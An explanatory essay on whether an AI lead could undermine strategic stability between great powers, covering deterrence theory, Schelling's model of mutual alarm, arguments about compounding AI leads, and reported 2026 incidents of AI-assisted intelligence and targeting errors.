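# Could an AI-driven strategic advantage end stability between great powers and make their conflict permanent?

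## What does stability between great powers mean?

Strategic stability exists when rival states have no good reason to strike each other first or, on wider definitions, to engage in an arms race. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both building nuclear weapons that could reach the other within hours. Governments and scholars have since used it to judge weapons, treaties and crises among the great powers, the few states strong enough to shape affairs far beyond their borders.

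More recently, some strategists have argued that artificial intelligence will let one great power anticipate its rivals faster and gain on them in many fields at once, so that no lasting balance can form between them and their rivalry becomes a permanent conflict. Whether that is plausible depends largely on which kind of stability a writer means and what would count as a permanent conflict.

### Deterrence and the ability to strike back

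Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making the expected cost exceed the expected gain. The standard example is Cold War Europe, where the Soviet army was much stronger than the conventional forces of the American-led NATO alliance. Washington threatened to answer an invasion with its full arsenal, including nuclear weapons, and then had to act only if the Soviets invaded. *Credible Commitments*, a text on threats and promises, adds that a rival can gradually weaken such a threat by taking steps too small to trigger it, such as sending "military advisors" where it would not dare to send an army.

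A threat to retaliate does little to deter an attack if a first strike can destroy the forces behind it. In 1941, American commanders in the Philippines had B-17 bombers lined up for quick take-off, hoping to deter Japan. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the parked bombers were such an attractive target that they drew the Japanese attack that destroyed them.

A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that this is far harder to achieve than most people assumed. One commentator had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter replied that even a dispersed and heavily sheltered bomber would have roughly one chance in a million of surviving such an attack.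 The threat to retaliate fails unless the force can do all six of the following: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

The balance of power is an older and looser idea. A balance exists when no state can dominate the rest, usually because the others arm or ally against the strongest, as Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia did against Napoleon. Balance in this sense does not guarantee deterrence, because two equal arsenals may deter nobody if both sit in the open. Deterrence is also possible without balance, since a few submarines that no one can find may deter a much larger force.

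### Fear in a crisis, fear in peacetime

Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the pressure to strike first during a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this pressure with the example of a burglary. A homeowner goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other may have the same fear. This gives both a reason to shoot first that neither had at the start.

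Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, tried to model this spiral mathematically, and the historian Benjamin Wilson has reconstructed the model. In the version that worked, each side has a warning system. A more sensitive system catches more real attacks, but it also mistakes more seagulls for bombers, which makes an accidental attack more likely. Each side keeps adjusting its own chance of a mistaken attack in response to the other's. According to Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, stability depends on a single condition, that the product of the two sides' rates of response is less than 1.

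Suppose, for illustration, that each side raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point for every point the other's goes up. The product of the two responses is 0.25, so a scare that first adds one point to one side's chance eventually adds 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.3 points. If each side responds with nine tenths of a point, the product is 0.81 and the same scare eventually adds more than 5 points. Deterrence can therefore be stable, in that the increase levels off, and still amplify every alarm. If the product is 1 or more, the chances keep rising instead of leveling off.

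Arms-race stability concerns the pressure to build more or newer weapons in peacetime. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) attributes this pressure to the same fear, that a government's nuclear forces would not survive an attack, acting over a longer period. A government with this fear can use its weapons within minutes, put them on alert or disperse them within hours or days, move existing missiles within months, or build new ones over years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev chose one of the slower responses in 1962, when he sent missiles to Cuba. He had learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer, and Acton thinks this partly prompted his decision. A major build-up of long-range Soviet weapons followed.

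Arming out of fear tends to spread because of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safe make another less safe, so both arm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping, but the same fleet could cut Germany off from its colonies and trade. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw a potential invasion force. Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memo about a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

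The dilemma is more severe for some states than for others. Jervis argues that a state able to survive a surprise attack can risk waiting to see what an ambiguous move means. This is one reason strategists consider second-strike forces so important.

### Narrow and wide definitions

In its narrow sense, strategic stability means that neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted this sense in a joint statement of June 1990, promising to "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and to give priority to weapons that could survive one (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The Russian arms-control scholar Alexei Arbatov (2022) still starts from that text. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which rivals deter each other and have no rational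 incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict.

The wider definition adds that neither side has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces. Its usual wording comes from Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the talks on New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* calls this definition the most common among nuclear specialists. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) applies it to AI in nuclear decision making, and *Stability by Any Other Name* (McDowell, 2025) uses it as the baseline for comparing official American and Russian documents.

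Warner counted this two-part definition as the narrowest of three. Some people use "strategic stability" to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, and others use it to mean peaceful relations in general. Acton would narrow the term further, so that stability fails only when a state changes its forces out of fear that an adversary might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Under his definition, a losing state that fired a nuclear weapon to stop a conventional invasion would not show that strategic stability had failed.

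Governments tend to use the term broadly, although Acton found that American officials mostly stay close to its nuclear sense. McDowell found that Russia's 2010 military doctrine combined familiar worries about missile defence with a warning about attempts to destabilise individual states, probably a reference to the popular uprisings in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) is broader still, covering issues from military alliances near other powers' borders to weapons in space. But it also includes a fear that fits the narrow sense exactly, that an enemy might destroy most of a country's missiles in a surprise attack and then shoot down the few that survived. Acton reports that some Chinese scholars believe stability requires rough equality, and doubt that the concept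 fits a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States.

The choice of definition matters a great deal for claims about AI. If fear of AI-guided weapons led two powers to enlarge their nuclear arsenals, they would already have lost stability in the wider sense, even if neither had any reason to fire first.

### Why the Cold War counts as stable

The Cold War was not stable in the everyday sense. In Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, one superpower fought forces that the other armed. In October 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on their border, China's defence minister put the country's nuclear forces on alert for fear of an imminent Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. Weeks later the Soviet Union may have put some of its nuclear forces on alert during a NATO exercise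 called Able Archer.

Strategists call the period stable anyway, because the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other. This is relative stability, a rivalry with disputes and small wars in which the great powers still avoid war with each other. The 1990 definition required no more than this. Troitskiy (2021) points out that it did not commit the two sides to avoiding all conflicts under any circumstances.

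Stability at the nuclear level may encourage fighting below it, since each side trusts the other not to escalate. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. Trinkunas and Lin see a possible case in Ukraine, where Russia invaded and Western states sent advanced weapons, each doing the other serious harm while fearing to use nuclear weapons. Some governments have also wanted slightly less stability than they could have had. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, recalls that in 1961 Schelling, who originated the idea of stability, advised President Kennedy to plan for using nuclear weapons as signals in the conflict over Berlin, raising the risk until Moscow backed down.

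It is hard to know how stable the Cold War was. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 44 years would have been about 64 per cent. The fact that no nuclear war happened is good evidence that the risk was not very high, though it does not show that the risk was negligible. Zatsepina notes that secrecy probably hides further close calls. The useful comparison for a world with AI is the imperfect, crisis-ridden stability that great powers have actually had, since it would be too easy to show that AI makes the world less stable than a perfectly calm past.

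### Four things "permanent conflict" could mean

Permanent conflict is hostile action between great powers that does not end in settlement, victory or exhaustion. Writers who predict it could mean at least four different futures.

Taken literally, permanent conflict between great powers would be continuous open war. The First World War suggests why this is rare, since it exhausted or toppled several of the empires that fought it in little more than four years.

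A second possibility is recurring great-power wars separated by temporary peace. Britain and France, for example, fought seven major wars between 1689 and 1815.

Conflict could also continue indefinitely below the level of open war, through cyberattack, sabotage and subversion. One example of such an act is Stuxnet, a computer virus discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Such conflict is compatible with strategic stability on both the narrow and the wide definition, and if the stability-instability paradox holds, nuclear stability may make it more common.

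Finally, an arms race could continue without end. This stretches the word "conflict", since two states can race for decades without attacking each other. Acton notes that the Soviet Union kept enlarging its arsenal long after it had a credible second-strike capability. Endless competition is also not always dangerous. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes a race that has a finish line and one winner from an "infinite game", such as commercial rivalry between AI platforms, in which several competitors can prosper.

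The claim that AI leads to permanent conflict has to be judged separately for each kind of conflict. Evidence that AI makes hacking cheaper would support a forecast of endless sabotage but have little bearing on open war. A permanent arms race might be plausible even if continuous war is not.

### The AI terms, and why the question arises now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work. A single AGI system could analyse satellite images, write software and draft a war plan about as well as the specialists who do those jobs today. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds skilled humans at most of this work. It might find weapons designs or strategies that no human staff would have thought of. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A state that leads in AI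 but still has to fear its rival's nuclear missiles does not have this advantage.

In late 2026 the main rivals are the United States and China, which Gavin calls today's technological superpowers, while Russia matters chiefly for its nuclear arsenal. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) observes that when officials in Washington warn about losing the AI race to China, the discussion quickly turns to military and economic advantage. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) expects AI to change what military power depends on, and Small Wars Journal's *The Code War* (2026) treats the pursuit of AGI as dangerous enough to call for cooperation instead of competition. Trinkunas and Lin warn that ubiquitous sensors, AI that processes their data, and precise conventional weapons could together put mobile nuclear forces, a foundation of deterrence,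 at risk. New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, has also recently ended.

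## Why might AI make that stability impossible?

Nuclear rivals could stop adding weapons at some point and still feel safe. The argument that AI makes stability impossible starts from the claim that AI rivals will never reach such a point. Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, argues that no "plateau of strategic stability" will come from a static balance of power negotiated like the one between the nuclear powers. The essay also ran as *Infinite Friction* (Watts Up With That?, 2026). On the news site WorldNetDaily, the essay's subheading adds that a plateau can come only from control "of the continuum". Taken literally, this rules out stability through a negotiated balance, but if "control" means control by a single power, stability could still come from one side winning.

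In the book *Genesis* and a 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and technology executives Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt warned of an existential security dilemma as superintelligence approaches. The first government to reach it might want above all to stop anyone else from following, and would have to assume its rivals were thinking the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of only months could be decisive, because AI systems would by then be doing AI research.

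Some writers argue that new weapons also undermine stability. A blog post from CWPS (2025) claims that cheap drones and AI have made attack stronger than defence, and predicts "an extended period of radical instability". Trinkunas and Lin write that emerging technologies are undermining the assumptions about rationality and deterrence on which strategic stability rests, partly because these technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons.

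Put together at full strength, the argument has five premises:

1. AI lets a state anticipate what its rival will do and act first.
2. The gain appears in many domains at once.
3. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has no level beyond which more of it adds little.
4. Rivals cannot observe or count each other's AI.
5. A lead in AI feeds on itself.

Therefore no balance between the rivals settles, and each must keep contesting the other's position.

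### Acting first, in every domain

Before a state can move an army, it has to move fuel, recall soldiers from leave and book trains. Intelligence agencies already look for these signs to anticipate a rival's moves, but analysts can read only a small part of what satellites and intercepts collect. An AI system that processed all of it might detect the preparations days earlier. It could also propose a response and test it against thousands of simulated replies. The state using the system would then be able to block some of its rival's moves before the rival made them.

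Armed forces are already building early versions of this. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System was fully operational, after exercises in which headquarters staff used it to follow events and speed up decisions. That is still far from knowing what a rival intends. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that prediction is the wrong benchmark. AI analysts could examine millions of scenarios instead of a handful, which would give leaders a fuller picture of how a crisis might escalate, though it probably wouldn't let them predict what will happen. Premise 1 requires only that one side's picture be reliably better than the other's.

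The second premise matters because rivals have usually balanced each other by being strong in different things, as NATO did when it set its nuclear threat against the larger Soviet army. If one country gained in codebreaking, submarine detection, drone production, and economic growth at the same time, its rival would have nothing left to offset the loss and nothing of equal value to trade in a negotiation. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which proposes deterring a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it, gives AI's reach into nearly everything "from medicine to finance to defense" as one reason AI competition could become more complex than nuclear competition.

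However, a lead in AI does not necessarily give a country an advantage in every domain where AI is used. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has claimed that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds the claim "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination. Manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also decide what a state can do. A country with slightly better software but far fewer shipyards may well gain in some domains and keep losing in others.

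### Why nuclear arsenals have a plateau

The argument depends most on the third premise, which is easiest to understand from the nuclear case. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense under Robert McNamara estimated that about 400 one-megaton warheads, if they reached the Soviet Union in retaliation, would kill some 30 per cent of its population and destroy 76 per cent of its industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise the deaths to 39 per cent but the industrial damage only to 77 per cent. The extra warheads were therefore unlikely to deter a Soviet leader whom the first 400 had not.

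Each additional warhead that can survive an attack and reach its target makes a nuclear threat noticeably worse, until a country has a few hundred. The threat then plateaus, because more warheads would mostly hit what others had already destroyed. Deterrence may require far fewer. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with two scholars of AI and deterrence, gives the example of a first strike that destroys 95 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal. The surviving 5 per cent could still do vast damage to the United States. If the arsenal had 600 warheads, 30 would survive.

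Both sides can also be on the plateau at once, which matters even more for stability. If 400 surviving warheads are enough to deter Moscow, they are enough whether Moscow has 400 or 4,000 of its own. Each government can therefore have enough without taking anything from the other, and once both do, neither has a strong reason to keep building. Governments don't always stop there, as the continued Soviet build-up showed, but the extra weapons gave them little benefit.

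AI might be different because its value in a contest depends on being better than the opponent's. In chess, for example, programs had been far stronger than any human for years by 2017. That year AlphaZero, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the best programs, and lost none. Being far better than humans did not protect Stockfish against a stronger program. If cyberattack and defence, or deception and its detection, work the same way, two rivals can never both have good enough AI, because whichever is behind will have a reason to catch up.

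Premise 3 is surely false for some military tasks. Once a country can identify every tank in a satellite image, a more capable system adds nothing to that job. The premise is more plausible for direct contests between thinking opponents, and the argument works only if such contests decide who holds power overall. Separately, the argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* leaves open whether progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long time, and advises strategists to test their plans against both.

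Nuclear stability is also less straightforward than it used to be. The Irregular Warfare Center points out that analysts built the theory around two powers, while China's growing arsenal is producing a rivalry among three. An American planner who thinks 400 surviving warheads are enough against Russia may want more if Russia and China could attack together, and China may then want more in response. The benefit of adding warheads therefore levels off somewhat unevenly, while the benefit of adding AI capability may not level off at all.

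Moratto rejects nuclear analogies, as do writers with quite different views. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such analogies have misdirected AI policy, and Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a nuclear framework inflates expectations of AI. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, the analogy fails because AI is less like a superweapon than people suppose, which gives little reason to expect endless conflict over it.

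### A lead that rivals cannot see

Nuclear weapons are hard to hide completely because silos show up in satellite photographs and test explosions shake the ground. Even so, the two superpowers struggled to agree on how to check each other. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that by early 1963 their difference over a comprehensive test ban came down to how many inspections each could make on the other's territory in a year. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. That summer they gave up on a complete ban and prohibited tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside. Underground testing went on for decades.

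Most of what matters in AI is hard to observe from outside, as the underground tests were. A satellite can find a data centre and measure roughly how much power it draws, but it can't show whether the computers inside are running a chatbot or planning a cyberattack, or whether last month's software update doubled what the system can do. A finished model is a file that fits on a handful of drives, so it is easy to hide. If neither side can tell who is ahead, each has to plan for the possibility that it is behind. A side that is ahead can't easily prove that it has stopped developing its systems, even if it wants to.

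Premise 5 explains why being behind would be so alarming. Time's essay warns that powerful AI may automate AI research, "giving the first nation to possess it an expanding lead" in offensive and defensive power. A short delay could then become a large gap in capability. Suppose two countries follow the same path, six months apart, and AI capability on some agreed measure doubles every year. The leader's AI is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. Now suppose that, at a certain level, AI takes over the research and the doubling time falls to one month. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader's AI has doubled in capability six more times and is 64 times as capable as the follower's, although the leader is still only six months ahead.

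This makes Aschenbrenner's claim about months more persuasive. But the figure of 64 measures only software, and a country also needs equipment to defend itself. It has to build factories to make new interceptors and find ships to carry new sensors. The leader has to turn its advantage into equipment before the follower catches up, and the faster AI improves, the shorter each stage of the lead becomes relative to the time needed to build that equipment.

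### Harder or impossible

Three of the premises make stability harder without ruling it out. If AI helps a state act first, rivals will worry more about surprise. If the gains come in many domains, states will have more to watch and negotiate. If neither side can count the other's AI, both will prepare for the worst. These problems are not new in kind. In Schelling's model, mutual alarm still levels off as long as the product of the two sides' rates of response is below 1. Faster anticipation and poorer information would plausibly raise that product, but they would make crisis stability impossible only if they kept it at 1 or above whatever the two governments did to calm things down.

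Some uses of AI could lower the risk to stability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the relationship between AI and stability is not strictly linear, since better systems might make nuclear operations safer and more reliable in some cases and cause overconfidence in others. For example, an AI that was less likely to mistake a flock of birds for bombers would help both sides.

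Stability is impossible only if both of the other two premises hold. If AI has no plateau but leads do not compound, the follower can keep catching up, and the two sides may stay close enough to deter each other. If leads do compound but more AI eventually adds little, the leader reaches the plateau first and the follower gets there later. The wait would be dangerous, but it would end in something like the nuclear balance.

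The list of premises also leaves out nuclear weapons. A country that is losing at AI can still use them to threaten its rival's cities. Sam Winter-Levy, speaking to 80,000 Hours, called nuclear deterrence a key check on the ability of even very advanced states to impose their will on weaker ones. AI would make stability impossible only if it removed that check and also kept improving without reaching a plateau.

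One argument is that AI could make missile defense much cheaper. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that each dollar spent on missiles currently forces the defender to spend ten, so defending against a large arsenal makes little sense. A country whose AI had automated most design and production might build interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival still paid $1 million for a missile, allowing it to buy ten interceptors for the price of one missile. These prices are hypothetical, and lower prices wouldn't ensure that the interceptors hit their targets. LawAI warns against assuming "arbitrarily powerful, even godlike" AIs that can do anything, however difficult, and this kind of argument invites that mistake. The claim that AI would make stability impossible is especially vulnerable to it, because the claim covers every level of AI the rivals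 might reach and every countermeasure they might try.

If both powers can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, the five premises support a weaker conclusion. The two powers might compete over AI without ever reaching a settled balance, yet never fight each other directly. Stability could then fail under the wide definition but hold under the narrow one, perhaps for as long as it did during the Cold War.

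### A contest that someone wins

Even if all five premises are true, the conflict need not be permanent, and two of them suggest that it would end. If a lead in AI helps the leader extend it, and more AI is always better, the lead should keep growing until the leader can do what it likes. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale describes the end of that process as a state able to disable every other nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Such a state would have a decisive strategic advantage, and the contest would be over. Aschenbrenner also expected the contest to end, and wanted the United States to establish a clear lead and then offer China a deal from a position of strength.

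Global Times' *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese state-run newspaper, criticises the belief that security requires a technological monopoly and that the competition must end with one side completely defeated. The newspaper has an interest in opposing American export controls. Still, a Chinese government that attributes this belief to Washington would have good reason to resist before the American lead became decisive. This makes the period before victory more dangerous, but not endless.

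A permanent conflict therefore requires a sixth premise, that a lead is always worth fighting for and never large enough to win. This is hard to reconcile with premise 5. It could be true if secrets leaked quickly, so that every lead shrank before its holder could use it, or if one country led in cyberattack and the other in drones, and neither could turn its advantage into general control. Nuclear weapons could have the same effect, because a leader that cannot disarm its rival cannot conquer it, and the rival can go on hacking, sabotaging and catching up. Nuclear deterrence, which weakens the case that AI makes stability impossible, would then be one of the better reasons to expect permanent conflict, at least below the level of open war.

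For the conflict to be permanent, the rivals must also never settle, but the people who warn most strongly about AI have tended to assume that they can. In *The Age of AI* (2021), Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher urged the leading AI powers to compare their military doctrines so that each would understand the other's motives and red lines. According to Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, they also wanted governments to moderate "the drive toward automaticity" and keep AI from taking irreversible actions faster than people could decide on them. Rivals could adopt both measures without agreeing on who was ahead, or on how much AI either of them should have.

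## Does faster anticipation weaken deterrence?

The threat of retaliation can still deter a government that can predict further ahead than its rival. Faster anticipation is most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders must quickly judge whether an attack is coming and whether waiting will make the attack worse. AI could make those judgments more accurate, but it could also reduce the time leaders have to make them.

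### Less time to decide

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than half that time. Officers must first detect the launch, rule out a fault and explain the options, which may leave the president only a few minutes to decide. AI could speed up the conventional fighting that comes before a nuclear launch, even though it does not shorten the missiles' flight. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, explains how faster conventional fighting could put pressure on nuclear decisions too.

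A government losing a war fought at machine speed may fear that it will be defeated, or its leaders killed, before it can make a considered decision about its nuclear weapons. It could adopt launch on warning, firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles, or pre-delegation, letting commanders in the field fire without further orders. Both policies make retaliation more certain but also make it easier for a mistake to start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union designed a similar system, Perimeter, during the Cold War. By most accounts, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Scholars disagree about whether it ever fully entered service.

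Horowitz also gives a reason to doubt that faster conventional war would change much. Nuclear plans already cover conventional wars that are going badly, so governments have prepared to make decisions quickly and under stress. That preparation is less reassuring where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack on one may look like an attack on the other.

If both sides react automatically, they also have less chance to interrupt an escalation. If the product of the two sides' rates of response in Schelling's model is 1.2, each full exchange of reactions makes the alarm 1.2 times larger, and ten exchanges make it about six times larger. Leaders have ten days to telephone each other if human staffs take a day over each exchange, but only ten minutes if software takes a minute. In ten minutes, they may not notice in time that anything is wrong.

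A rival may nevertheless find a threat of retaliation more credible if it is automated, because a frightened leader couldn't call it off. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But deterrence also requires reassurance, because a rival has no reason to hold back if it expects to be punished anyway. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) argues that speed and autonomy strengthen the threat but weaken the reassurance. Faster punishment is harder to block, but it may also be impossible to stop once the rival has backed down.

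Lonergan adds that deterrence will depend partly on private companies, whose interests may differ from the government's. This has already caused friction. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Anthropic's AI system, Claude, to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States. A defence official described the answer from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an offer to take a call and work it out. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let Claude be used for missile defence.

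AI could also give leaders more time. If officers now need eight minutes to confirm a launch and a better system lets them do it in three, the president has five more minutes to think. Horowitz considers this one of the better arguments for AI in early warning, because people under severe time pressure tend to rely on snap judgements. The benefit lasts only if governments use the extra minutes to think instead of planning to fire sooner.

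### When fear is enough to strike

The homeowner in Schelling's burglary example may shoot only because the burglar might. Some invented losses can illustrate how AI could change that choice for a government. The government would lose 60 if it struck first, because some enemy weapons would survive and retaliate. It would lose 100 if it were struck first, and nothing if nobody attacked.

Let *p* be the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting costs 100*p* on average, while striking first costs 60 whatever the enemy had planned. Striking is therefore cheaper once *p* is above 60 per cent. If AI locates so many of the enemy's weapons that a first strike would cost only 20, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. (Whether AI could do this to a large nuclear arsenal is disputed.)

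Suppose that two such governments are in a crisis and each sees a 30 per cent chance that the other will strike. Both would wait if their thresholds for striking first were 60 per cent, but both would strike if the thresholds were 20 per cent, even though neither wanted a war or had learned anything new about the other's intentions. Their estimates would probably also rise above 30 per cent, because each would know that the other's threshold had fallen.

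AI could also raise the threshold, which is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck. Suppose faster warning lets a government scatter its bombers and mobile missiles in time, which reduces the loss from being struck from 100 to 75. If the loss from striking first stays at 60, the threshold rises from 60 to 80 per cent. It is higher still if the other side has a secure second-strike capability. If even the best first strike would leave several of the attacker's cities destroyed, the loss from striking first might be 95, against 100 from being struck, and a government would have to be 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking first made sense.

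If an enemy is about to attack on 100 of 10,000 tense occasions, a warning system that detects 99 per cent of attacks will raise 99 true alarms. It will also raise false alarms on some of the other 9,900.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true | Mistaken strikes with a 60% threshold | Mistaken strikes with a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% | 0 | 99 |
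| 0.1% | 99 | about 10 | 91% | about 10 | about 10 |

With a threshold of 20 per cent, the government acts on every alarm from either system, so the better system cuts the number of mistaken strikes from 99 to about 10. With a threshold of 60 per cent, the better system raises the number from zero to about 10. The government never acts on the poorer system's alarms, because only half of them are right, but it acts on all of the better system's alarms, because 91 per cent of them are right. It still considers itself better off, because it also strikes first on the 99 occasions when the attack is real.

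The assumed 1 per cent chance of attack matters a great deal. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, which is still high for an ordinary day, an alarm from even the better system is right only about 9 per cent of the time. That helps to explain why Stanislav Petrov was wise to distrust the Soviet satellites in 1983. If a serious crisis raises the chance to 5 per cent, an alarm from the poorer system is right 84 per cent of the time. The same warning equipment can therefore be fairly harmless in peacetime and dangerous in a crisis.

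### Trusting the machine too much

These calculations assume that a government knows how often its warning system is wrong. There are too few real nuclear attacks for an AI system to learn from, so developers would have to train it on simulated ones. A system with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent in simulations might have a much higher rate in a real crisis, especially if an enemy was trying to fool it.

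People also tend to trust machines more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants monitored a system, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable information. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft that their system had wrongly identified as hostile.

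Horowitz expects this problem to change as armed forces gain experience. People may trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after some accidents, and only later about as much as it deserves. Too little trust can also be dangerous, because officers might ignore an AI system that had correctly recognised a false alarm. The first period is the most dangerous if enthusiasm leads armed forces to deploy a system before it is reliable.

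An incident in the spring of 2026 suggests that parts of the American military are in that period. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report, circulated during the war with Iran, which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report (Biddle, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The military called off the operation after officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

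One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war". The second claim may be too strong, since boarding a ship does not usually lead to war, though boarding a Chinese one by force would have been a serious provocation. The incident shows how a single analyst's mistake can reach commanders as finished intelligence. It also shows that checking can work when there is time for it. Officials could go back to the evidence because a ship takes days to reach port, but they would have only minutes after a warning of incoming missiles.

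### AI and targeting in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gives more evidence of how AI works under pressure. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, earlier reports described it as the first war in which American forces used AI at scale to select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the Maven system, made by the software company Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from this how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams can work at once.

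One of the strikes hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports 175 to 180 deaths, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, while The Decoder estimates that 120 children died. Admiral Brad Cooper said that American forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets, and insisted that humans had approved the strike.

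The cause is still in dispute. CNN reported that a Defense Intelligence Agency database listed the building as a military site although it had been a school for years. The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators had found two main failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share information. Officials cited by Newsweek also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

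An outdated database or an analyst's unread note could have caused the error without any AI. AI might have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them, but it is hard to know whether that happened in Minab without the Pentagon's findings. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving a strike sees the same outdated record as the software. The same problem applies to warnings of attack, when the leader formally in charge may know only what the system has reported.

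More accurate information would not solve the whole problem either. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could lead to nuclear war by amplifying ordinary weaknesses of human judgement. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. Each participant read that the strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Of those given the lower figure, 31.6 per cent preferred the strike to continuing the war, compared with 27.6 per cent of those given the higher figure.

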